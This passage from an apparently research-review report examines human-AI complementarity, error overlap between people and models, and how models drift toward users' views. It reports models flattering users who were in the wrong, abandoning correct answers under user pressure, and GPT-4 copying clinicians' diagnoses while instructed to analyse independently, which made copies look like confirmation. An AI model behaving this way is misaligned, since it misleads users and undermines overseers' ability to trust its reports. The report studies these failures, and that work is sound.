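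Later evidence on the overall loss is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no clear effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, a possible sign that newer systems were easier to work with. But the loss reappeared in 2026, when Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies. They estimated the loss at 0.35 standard deviations. Without eight outlying experiments it fell to 0.20, which was still statistically significant. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, although the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

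A more hopeful reading is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only ten papers included any conditions with such feedback.

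Explanations of the AI's answers seemed to harm pairs' performance unless the pairs also received feedback. Pairs who received explanations without feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner. Those who received both did 0.30 better, but this estimate rests on 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero. No study in the set had assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. Feedback would also be hard to provide in many professions. A doctor may learn the right diagnosis weeks later or never, and Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

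### Gains when the AI is right, losses when it is wrong

Riedl and Weidmann worked out which correct answers a pair gains and loses because of the AI, something an average over whole studies does not show. They used an experiment that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, the source of the one-way advice data mentioned earlier. Of the 1,621 participants, 283 answered alone, and the others first saw an AI's answer, its confidence and, in most conditions, an explanation. The AI was a conventional text classifier trained for each task. Its answers were fixed in advance and identical for everyone, so participants' opinions could not influence them.

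In two tasks, participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with 50 book reviews in one and 50 beer reviews in the other. The third task had 20 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Ideal choice between the two | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | 96.9% | 38% |
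| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 97.8% | 36% |
| Logical reasoning | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 85.5% | 21% |

People working with the AI achieved complementarity on every task. But their accuracy improved only on questions the AI got right, by 6.3, 11.3 and 24.7 percentage points on the three tasks. On the 23 questions the AI got wrong, its advice always lowered accuracy, by an average of 10.9 to 14.2 points depending on the task.

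By these figures, the advice in the logical reasoning task added about 16 right answers per 100 questions and removed about 5. The gains exceeded the losses because the AI was right nearly two thirds of the time. With a less accurate AI, the same habits would have produced a smaller benefit, since people were not correcting the AI's mistakes.

Participants also differed widely in how much they deferred to the AI. Someone who defers readily will look skilled when the AI is usually right and careless when it is often wrong, even if their judgment hasn't changed. A high joint score in a single experiment is therefore weak evidence that a person can tell good advice from bad.

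The logical reasoning result may also depend on the particular questions used. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the 20 questions as a sample of those the test could have used, the estimated advantage over the better partner was 4.2 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 9.9. The advantage remained for both kinds of review.

The gains from conversation described earlier do not show what an independent AI contributes, because a chatbot reads what the user writes.

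### Physicians and advice with sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied doctors who could inspect the evidence behind an AI's answer. Their system, CORA, searches clinical guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages, then uses a language model to answer the question and cite them. The study used Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

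The 46 physicians, who worked in dermatology in 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

By the human baseline, this is a large success. But CORA alone was more accurate than the assisted physicians. The published counts imply that it was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). At least one of the two answers, the physician's first or CORA's, was right in 692 decisions (94.0%). The physicians could have gained five more percentage points by following CORA every time. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes this strategy as an easy way to beat unaided people when the AI is more accurate than they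 are.

The physicians followed CORA selectively. They adopted its answer 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own 64.6% of the time when they had been right and CORA was wrong. They therefore resolved about 64% of these disagreements correctly. CORA was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements, so they would have needed to resolve 78% correctly to match it.

Sources that seemed supportive made physicians more willing to accept both good and bad advice:

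| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong first answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Kept a right first answer when CORA was wrong | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians had some reason to rely on the sources. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the three found a supportive source, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But a passage can be about the right disease without showing that the answer is correct. When physicians thought a source supported one of CORA's mistakes, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions.

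Chanda and colleagues emphasise this danger, and a doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis may do serious harm. But the physicians lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice. They turned down a right answer from CORA 61 times and gave up their own right answer for a wrong one 17 times. More than half of the rejections occurred when they saw no supportive source, though CORA was still right in 50 of the 75 disagreements under that condition. The radiologists in the MRI study described earlier made the same kind of mistake.

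The effect of the sources is less certain than it appears from the percentages. Only 48 decisions tested whether physicians could resist wrong advice. The physicians also rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those already convinced by the answer may have rated the sources more favorably. An experiment would have to vary the sources at random to test whether they influenced the physicians' decisions. Because every physician answered alone first, some of the overall improvement may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

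### A stronger AI raises the bar

The physician study and the pooled diagnoses used models well behind the best of late 2026, and the older experiments mostly used image or text classifiers. With better models, a pair can more easily outperform an unaided person but has fewer model errors to correct. Chanda and colleagues also tested CORA with GPT-5 on a larger set of dermatology questions, where it was right 93.0% of the time. Physicians could add at most 7 points to that, and only by correctly answering questions that GPT-5 missed and recognising that their own answers were right.

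Formulas for combining human and AI answers have the same problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined answers from people and GPT-5-mini on tasks relevant to AI oversight. Choosing between the answers by confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, only slightly above the AI's 68.9% alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, but the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items those were.

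The models also have less to add when the human side is stronger, as pooled diagnoses show. Groups of five physicians missed the right diagnosis in only 22% of cases. When they did, the models supplied it 17% to 32% of the time, compared with 31% to 51% when a single physician missed it. A higher score for either partner is still good for patients, even if it makes complementarity harder to achieve.

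Amin and colleagues describe the limits of complementarity in a theoretical model of people who use advice imperfectly. The AI has to pass one threshold of ability before its advice helps more than it misleads. Past a second threshold, people lose so much by misusing the advice that the AI does better deciding alone. Complementarity is possible only between the two thresholds. If the AI and the person share less than half of their evidence, even a weak AI helps and only the second threshold matters. As the overlap in evidence grows, the first threshold rises and the second falls, until no level of AI ability makes the pair better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

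## How far human and AI errors overlap before the AI sees the user's view

People and AIs often make the same mistakes even when neither has seen the other's answer. Researchers need to measure this overlap first, or they may blame the AI's mirroring of the user for errors the two would have shared anyway.

### Estimating the overlap

To estimate error correlation, researchers give a person and an unexposed AI the same cases, mark each answer right or wrong, and count how often both are wrong. Shi and colleagues subtract the share of cases both would get wrong by chance and call the difference the *excess joint error*. It is about nine percentage points for their panels and AI, which corresponds to the error correlation of about 0.4 calculated earlier.

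If each partner's accuracy stays the same, each additional point of excess joint error lowers their ceiling by one point. Correlations are harder to compare between studies because the highest possible value depends on how accurate the partners are. If one partner is wrong on half of the cases and the other on 31%, the correlation cannot exceed 0.67, even if the first partner shares every mistake the second one makes.

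The measured overlap also depends on whether the human answer comes from one person or a panel. A majority vote removes many careless slips but leaves the mistakes people tend to share, so an AI's errors may overlap more with a panel's than with a single user's.

### Hard questions create overlap without copying

Suppose half of a doctor's cases are easy and half are hard. The doctor and the AI are each right on 95% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones, and within each half their errors are independent. Each is right 75% of the time overall, so if their errors were independent across the whole set, they would both be wrong on 6.25% of cases. But they are both wrong on 20.25% of the hard cases and 0.25% of the easy ones, which averages to 10.25% of all cases. Their errors have a correlation of 0.21 because they find the same cases hard, even though neither copied the other.

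More generally, if the person and the AI err independently on any given case, the excess joint error equals the covariance, across cases, between their chances of error. It is positive whenever the same cases tend to be hard for both.

Pooling easy and hard tests also has this effect, and published accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of its size. Xu and colleagues combined eight sets of questions in their main comparison. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, people were right 12.5% of the time and the AI 19.3%. On Hidden Agenda, where the task is to spot an AI tutor manipulating its user, both scored above 80%. Differences in accuracy across the eight sets account for about 3.5 points of excess joint error, roughly half the study's total. For Shi and colleagues' study, the same calculation attributes 1.7 of about 9 points to such differences. The rest arises within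 individual sets, but questions within a set also vary in difficulty, so it isn't a clean measure of shared bias either.

Researchers can detect mirroring even when the same cases are hard for both people and AI, by comparing the AI's answers to those cases with and without exposure to the user's view. The difficulty stays constant, so if excess joint error rises by more than random variation would explain, the exposure is the likely cause. Researchers can also compare an exposed AI's mistakes with those of people whose opinions it did not see. Mirroring should mainly increase the overlap with the AI's own user, whereas hard questions increase it with everyone.

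### People and AI checking AI output

Two related 2026 studies measured the overlap on tasks that matter for overseeing AI, such as checking facts, spotting deception and judging whether an action is safe. In both, the human answer was the majority or most common answer of about three online raters working without the study's AI assistance, and the AI answered without seeing the raters' views.

| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
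|---|---|---|
| AI | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Items compared | 952 | 3,957 |
| People alone | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People right, AI wrong | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Ceiling | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Error correlation | about 0.3 | about 0.4 |
| Gain from choosing between answers | 0.4 points | −0.3 points on average |

The correlation for Xu and colleagues is calculated from their published figures and assumes that the 8.9% holds for the 952 test items. It suggests that people corrected few of the AI's mistakes mainly because they were much less accurate than the AI, not because their errors overlapped unusually strongly with the AI's. Even if the errors had been independent, people this accurate would have been right and the AI wrong on only 15.5% of items.

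The overlap may also be somewhat inflated. Xu and colleagues let raters use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI exclusively, so some of the mistakes counted as human may have come from a chatbot.

In the later study, Shi and colleagues chose tasks that would leave room for human corrections. They looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. They reviewed more than forty candidate benchmarks, and the most common reason for rejecting one was that AI already did too well on it. The larger share of human corrections in that study therefore does not mean that people are becoming more useful as AI improves, and a typical user's questions may leave much less room for correction.

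Some of the differences between people and AI were systematic. In one dataset, people and Sonnet judged whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. Among tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But people were more cautious overall, and on safe tasks Sonnet was right in 15 of the 16 disagreements. In the Hidden Agenda conversations, Xu and colleagues found that people caught attempts to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI caught suspicious links.

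These differences produced no substantial gain in either study. Xu and colleagues measured a 0.4-point improvement, but their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true improvement could be zero. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and partners. Even when they chose the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below the better partner alone.

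One reason is that an AI can be consistently wrong. Shi and colleagues asked each model for five answers and treated agreement among them as confidence. On 39 unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times while people were right, so the rule kept Sonnet's answer. On the deception tasks in the earlier study, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

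### Benefiting from an AI of uncertain quality

A user with a new kind of question may not know how good the AI is in general. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder ask when such a user can still be sure of benefiting from the AI's answer.

The model concerns forecasts of some true value θ, such as the effect of a planned experiment. The person's forecast φH and the AI's forecast φA each reflect the truth plus some noise. The person knows how reliable their own forecasts are, and can cheaply collect AI forecasts to see how closely these follow their own. But finding out how well the AI tracks the truth requires real outcomes, which may be slow or expensive to obtain. The person has only a minimum they are willing to assume for how well it does so.

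The person can add a weighted version of the AI's forecast to their own, giving φH + b·φA. This lowers the expected squared error only if the AI's forecast helps predict the person's own error, θ − φH. For a person whose forecasts are already calibrated, the relevant covariance is

Cov(θ − φH, φA) = N·Cov(θ, φA) − Cov(φH, φA | θ)

where N = Var(φH | θ) / Var(φH) is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. The first term grows when the AI tracks the truth well and the person has much left to learn. The second subtracts the overlap in their errors, measured with the truth held fixed.

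A guarantee has to hold in the worst case the person considers possible. Let δ be the lowest plausible value of Cov(θ, φA) and γ the highest plausible covariance between the errors. Some positive weight on the AI's forecast is then certain to help exactly when

γ < N·δ

If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any AI that tracks the truth even slightly meets the condition. If they are positively correlated, the AI has to be better, or the person worse, to make up for the overlap.

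Suppose that the true values and the AI's forecasts both have a variance of 1, the person's expected squared error is 0.40, N is 0.4 and δ is 0.5. The guaranteed result then depends on the error correlation:

- At −0.24, the person can be sure of reducing the error to 0.31.
- At zero, the guaranteed error is 0.36.
- At 0.24, it is 0.39.
- From about 0.47 upwards, the person has no guarantee of any improvement.

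An AI that fails the condition may still be useful. A person who knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth could benefit from any that added information to their own. The guarantee is weaker than complementarity, because Byun and Wilder compare the combined forecast with the person alone and not with the AI alone.

### Measured overlap in forecasts

Byun and Wilder then checked whether current models meet the favourable condition, in which model errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with human errors. They compared GPT-5 with expert human forecasters on 181 questions about future events from the ForecastBench benchmark, and GPT-5-mini with people who had predicted the results of 43 social-science survey experiments.

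The errors were positively correlated in both cases, so the researchers tried prompts designed to make the models err differently:

| Instruction to the model | Error correlation, ForecastBench | Error correlation, survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Give an ordinary forecast | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Estimate the human error and adjust for it | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Go against typical forecasters | 0.498 | −0.338 |
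| Avoid the reasoning behind its own first answer | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Avoid the reasoning a person gave | 0.985 | not tested |
| Ignore background information | 0.967 | not tested |

Of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, some of which are not listed here, only the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments made the correlation negative. Combining those forecasts with the human ones reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with calibrated human forecasts alone, while the ordinary prompt reduced it by about 3%. The contrarian prompt also made GPT-5-mini less accurate on its own, so its forecasts were useful when combined statistically with human forecasts but worse as direct advice.

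Two of the prompts showed the model human judgments, one through a summary of the human forecasts and the other through a person's reasoning. On ForecastBench the correlation rose under both, even though the model was instructed to correct the human error or reason differently. The increases are small, and problems with the ForecastBench figures make them hard to interpret.

The first problem is that the reported forecasts are less accurate than answering 50% to every yes/no question, which would give a mean squared error of 0.25. The human forecasts have an error of 0.514, and GPT-5's have an error of 0.451. The contrarian prompt, which asked for an "unreasonable" prediction, cut the model's error to 0.216. Reversed outcome labels could produce this pattern, though other mistakes in matching forecasts to outcomes might also explain it. Reversed labels would also tend to inflate the correlation.

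The second problem would remain even if the data were correct. If researchers calculate each error as the forecast minus the outcome, both errors contain the same outcome. For example, two forecasters might know nothing about a set of events, half of which will happen, and each give random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.96 because both forecasts are far too low when an event happens and far too high when it does not. The theoretical condition avoids this by holding the truth fixed, and under that measure the two forecasters' errors do not overlap.

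The 0.963 figure is therefore a poor baseline for judging how much mirroring adds. The 0.216 from the survey experiments is more plausible but comes from a small set of studies.

Researchers also cannot assume that a relationship between human and AI forecasts carries over to new topics. Byun and Wilder learned how to weight the two forecasts using some survey topics, then applied those weights to another topic. For framing experiments, the squared error was almost the same as with weights learned on that topic, but for immigration attitudes it was about six times as high. Studies of mirroring should therefore measure their baseline on the same kind of question they use in the test.

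### Whether a second model adds independence

Asking another model may not help a user who worries that an AI is echoing them, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. This happened more often when the models were accurate, and when they came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. The measure excludes agreement on right answers, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of question difficulty, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and accurate models may choose them for similar reasons.

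*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much overlapping errors can limit the accuracy of a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models also lowered the vote's accuracy, so overlap doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Still, if errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right on 75% of yes/no questions would be right about 98% of the time.

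*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made little difference. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good models lowers the squared error by only about 15%. The reduction would be 53% at a correlation of 0.2, which is within the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites for human forecasters. Shared outcomes may inflate the models' figure here too, so the comparison with people is fair only if the human studies calculated errors the same way.

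In the clearest comparison, Shi and colleagues tested people and two models, Sonnet and Gemini, on the same items. The two models' errors correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.41 for errors by people and a model. Adding Gemini to Sonnet raised the ceiling on accuracy from Sonnet's own 67.0% to 74.9%, while adding a panel of people raised it to 79.1%. The panels were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes on seven of the eight datasets. The pooled medical diagnoses described earlier showed a similar pattern.

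## How the AI's answer moves toward the user's

People and AIs share many errors before either sees the other's answer, and they can share more once the AI has the user's opinion. The AI's answer may move toward the user's because its training rewarded agreement, because it treats the opinion as evidence about the case, or because a stored profile supplies an opinion the user never typed.

### Training on human approval

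Developers usually refine a chatbot with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers higher. If raters favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model scores those answers higher and the chatbot learns to agree with users.

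*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward and then to a more agreeable chatbot, and notes that earlier evidence for this was mostly observational. Much of that evidence comes from a 2024 paper by Sharma and colleagues. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), raters in an Anthropic dataset tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training against reward models sometimes made answers less truthful.

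People's preference for more agreeable answers is fairly weak. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human ratings. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, the winning answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

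Raters often had good reason to prefer agreement, because the user was right. The datasets differed most where the user was wrong. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So the incentive to agree depends a good deal on who the raters are and what they are asked to do. Even when the ratings are sound, a chatbot may learn to agree with the user rather than with the truth, because if users in the data are usually right, both predict approval almost equally well.

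Developers can also have another AI grade a model's answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges that rewarded values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the judges' AI-written instructions treated these values as agreement with the user. Those for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models trained this way agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the judges rewarded the opposite values. The gap had been only 0.3 points after ten steps. But the researchers had picked 20 values that were likely to increase agreement, and 20 random ones increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

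Users' own feedback can also move a model's answers toward theirs. OpenAI withdrew one sycophantic update and partly blamed the problem on giving too much weight to signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), which recounts the episode, adds a theoretical reason why even users who care about accuracy might reward agreement. People tend to accept answers they expected and check answers that surprise them. A model that gains from looking reliable therefore does best by shifting its answers toward the user's expectations, where its mistakes are less likely to be noticed. Without this selective checking, the theory can predict that the model will instead exaggerate its differences from the user to look well informed.

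### A stated opinion as evidence

A language model produces its answer from everything in its context. If the doctor types "I think this was a seizure", that sentence affects the answer much as a line in the case notes does. Some of the shift toward the user's view may therefore come from this ordinary use of context rather than from a tendency to please the user.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested how four models respond when a prompt endorses a wrong answer. The models were Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6 from OpenAI. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added one sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible. The sentence presented that option as the user's belief or attributed it to a friend,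 a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool.

The models moved toward the wrong answer no matter who endorsed it, but credible sources moved them far more than the user did. The models followed a source that the prompt described as right 90% of the time more often than one described as right 20% of the time. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers sided with the professor more often than with the user. This is roughly what one would expect if the models were weighing evidence. But they also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from an acquaintance of the user, so they do seem to give the user's claims some extra weight.

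The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's wrong belief had about the same effect in both conditions, although separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would read the answer. This is evidence against the idea that a model works out the right answer and then adjusts it for its audience. Training on approval could still be a cause, since it could teach a model to give users' claims too much weight regardless of who reads the answer.

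Shapira and colleagues searched two smaller open models for the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour, that contributed most to giving in to the user. Setting 1,000 of them to zero, out of billions, made the models less deferential and left their general abilities largely intact, but it also made them less willing to accept corrections from experts and textbooks. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. Repeating the original search with new examples gave a higher overlap of 70–85%, which suggests that the two behaviours depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

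### When the update is too large

An AI that ignores the user's opinion also makes a mistake if the user knows something relevant. Bayes' rule specifies how far new evidence should change a probability, so it shows how far the AI can reasonably move toward the user's opinion.

Suppose the AI uses only the case notes and estimates an 80% chance of a heart problem and a 20% chance of a seizure, or odds of 4 to 1. The doctor suspects a seizure. If the doctor is right 75% of the time for both conditions, and for reasons unrelated to the AI's evidence, this opinion multiplies the odds of a seizure by 0.75/0.25 = 3. The odds become 4 to 3, so the AI should lower its probability of a heart problem to 57% but still give it as the answer. If the doctor is right 90% of the time, the multiplier is 9, the probability of a heart problem falls to 31%, and the AI should change its answer to a seizure.

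An AI over-updates if it switches to "seizure" for the first doctor, or if it applies the full multiplier to a doctor who formed the suspicion by reading the same notes. The AI has already counted that evidence, so the doctor's opinion should count for less, and for almost nothing if the doctor's reading adds no skill of its own. In an ordinary conversation, the AI rarely knows how accurate the doctor is or where the suspicion came from.

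*BASIL* (2025) tests whether a model follows Bayes' rule. Researchers ask the model for its probabilities before and after new information, use its own estimates to calculate what Bayes' rule would give, and measure the difference. The test detects a model that shifts further than its own estimates justify, but it can miss one whose shift is consistent with those estimates if they overstate how reliable users are.

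*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) takes a simpler approach. It counts how often a model drops a right answer because the user merely asserts a wrong one, and how often it corrects a wrong answer after seeing real evidence. It presents the evidence both as a reference note and in the user's own words, to check whether the model responds to the content or to who supplied it.

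Studies that test only wrong opinions can't make this distinction, since a model that ignores every user opinion would get a perfect score. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) therefore argues for testing right and wrong beliefs together. It also notes that some models become uncertain about a right answer when the user states a wrong belief. These models haven't adopted the user's error, but the human-AI pair has still lost the correct answer.

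### A trial that asked the AI to think independently

The trial by Everett and colleagues, introduced at the start with the heart-block example, tested both arrangements. The 70 clinicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 that had custom instructions. In one group, clinicians pasted in the case and saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, clinicians answered first, using ordinary references, and then pasted in the case together with their answers. The system also marked which diagnoses came from the clinician, which from the AI and which from both.

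Graders who didn't know where an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps on a 19-point scale:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered before the AI | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both workflows clearly did better than ordinary references. The 3-point difference between them could be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better, which was statistically significant.

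The paper reports the AI's score when working alone as 90% in its abstract and 87% in its results section. The abstract may have rounded the median of 89.5% given in the discussion. The 87% is the fairer figure to compare with the clinicians' scores, because they are also averages. It comes from 30 graded responses by an AI that had not seen any clinician's answers. Neither group of clinicians scored significantly differently from the AI alone, so the trial offers no evidence of complementarity.

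The instructions told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answers, but the facilitator noticed during the sessions that it didn't seem to do so. The researchers then drew 29 cases in which the clinician went first and 29 in which the AI did, matched across two of the six vignettes. They checked how often the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three diagnoses from a clinician's initial list. It contained all three in 48% of cases (14 of 29) when the clinician went first, and in 3% (1 of 29) when the AI went first and had never seen the list used for comparison. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

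The analysis was unplanned and used a small sample covering only two vignettes. Still, the difference is far too large to dismiss as ordinary variation, and the comparison is good because the 3% allows for diagnoses that anyone would think of. Telling a model to work independently doesn't remove the clinician's list from its context, so the list can still influence every word it writes.

The copying also undermined the system's comparison of the two analyses. A diagnosis the AI had copied from the clinician would appear as one both had reached, and a reader would naturally take this as confirmation.

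The trial can't show how much accuracy the AI lost by copying clinicians. The researchers graded the AI's own answers only when it had gone first, so there is no score for its answers after it had seen a clinician's. The difference between the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of mirroring either, because the AI's analysis may also influence clinicians who see it first.

### The same cases before and after exposure

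Lopez and colleagues, who include several of the trial's researchers, ran the comparison that the trial lacked. They tested 21 variants of eight models, counting different reasoning settings as separate variants, on 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each variant analysed every case 20 times under each of three conditions: with the case alone, with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and with a misleading list. When they included a list, they told the model not to mimic the clinician.

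Seeing the expert's list made the models' answers much more similar to it. The share of runs that included at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share for next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Strong models and experts often think of the same diseases even without exposure, so counting agreement only after exposure would have greatly exaggerated how much the models mirrored the expert.

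The researchers also gave GPT-4o the lists that real clinicians had written in the earlier trial. The share of runs with at least three matching diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%, so the result from the 58 sampled cases is much less likely to have been a fluke.

Expert input raised the share of runs in which the model's list included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. The gains ranged from 9.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting to 44.2 for a Qwen3 model without extended reasoning. Misleading input lowered the share by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while the two Gemini 3 Pro variants hardly changed.

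Part of the models' 20.4-point gain reflects copying, because the expert's list always contained the right diagnosis. A program that finds the right diagnosis in 75% of cases could add the expert's list to its own and score 100%, a gain of 25 points, without reasoning any better. The researchers could not separate this copying from better reasoning, so the results don't show that sharing an opinion helps about four times as much as it harms.

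Ranking the right diagnosis first is a somewhat harder test, because copying a list doesn't by itself put that diagnosis at the top. Expert input made all 21 model variants more likely to rank it first, so some models may have used the list intelligently. Misleading input made 13 of the 21 less likely to rank it first.

The two effects differ even more for the pair, because the clinician gains nothing when the AI repeats a right diagnosis the clinician already has. The pair's ceiling is therefore 100% with the expert's list, whatever the AI answers, but with the misleading list it falls by one point for each point of accuracy the AI loses.

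The overall effect depends on how often clinicians are wrong. In the trial data, 25 of the 92 clinicians' lists missed both the right diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. If clinicians missed the diagnosis as often on the published cases, the average loss of 5.4 points would lower the ceiling across all cases by about 1.5 points, and GPT-4o's loss would lower it by about 8.

The misleading list was also a mild test in one respect, because nobody argued for a particular wrong disease. The researchers made the list by deleting the right diagnosis from the expert's list and replacing the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The models that did worse had dropped the right diagnosis because it was missing from the list.

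In a further experiment, a simulated clinician argued with the models. GPT-4o gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one in 100% of runs, but it also gave up a right diagnosis for a plausible wrong one in 97%, so its agreement was almost no evidence of who was right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning abandoned a right diagnosis in only about 6–7% of runs, but it accepted a valid correction in only about 27%. Without reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 86.4% of valid corrections and gave in to 45.7% of the wrong arguments. The two rates come from different runs, since a model can only abandon an answer it has given, but they suggest that the models that were better at resisting wrong arguments were also harder to persuade when the clinician was right.

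### Opinions the user never typed

An assistant can also learn the user's views from memory. Jain, Park and colleagues tested this with the two weeks of real conversations mentioned earlier. Their 38 participants, all students in the United States, chatted with GPT 4.1 Mini and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave several models new questions, along with either these conversations or a memory profile that a model had written from them.

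One set of questions tested *agreement sycophancy*, which the study defines as excessive agreement or flattery that protects the user's self-image. The researchers adapted ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person describing the conflict to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows how often this happened without context, and the change in percentage points when the model had context:

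| Model | Without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

A one-page summary of a person often had more effect on the AI's answer than the full record of what that person had said. But the summary came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of the difference.

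The other questions tested *perspective sycophancy*, which means framing information to fit the user's outlook without necessarily endorsing the user's statements. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the participant's conversations. Participants rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics on a four-point scale. On average, adding the conversations made no significant difference, but the effect depended on whether the model could infer the participant's politics. When it inferred them very accurately, its explanations scored higher than when it could infer nothing, by about 0.4 points for Claude and about 0.25 for GPT.

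Perspective sycophancy is closer to the mirroring this report is about, because it requires information about the user's views. Agreement sycophancy can rise without that information. Conversations that had nothing to do with the participant still raised it by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content.

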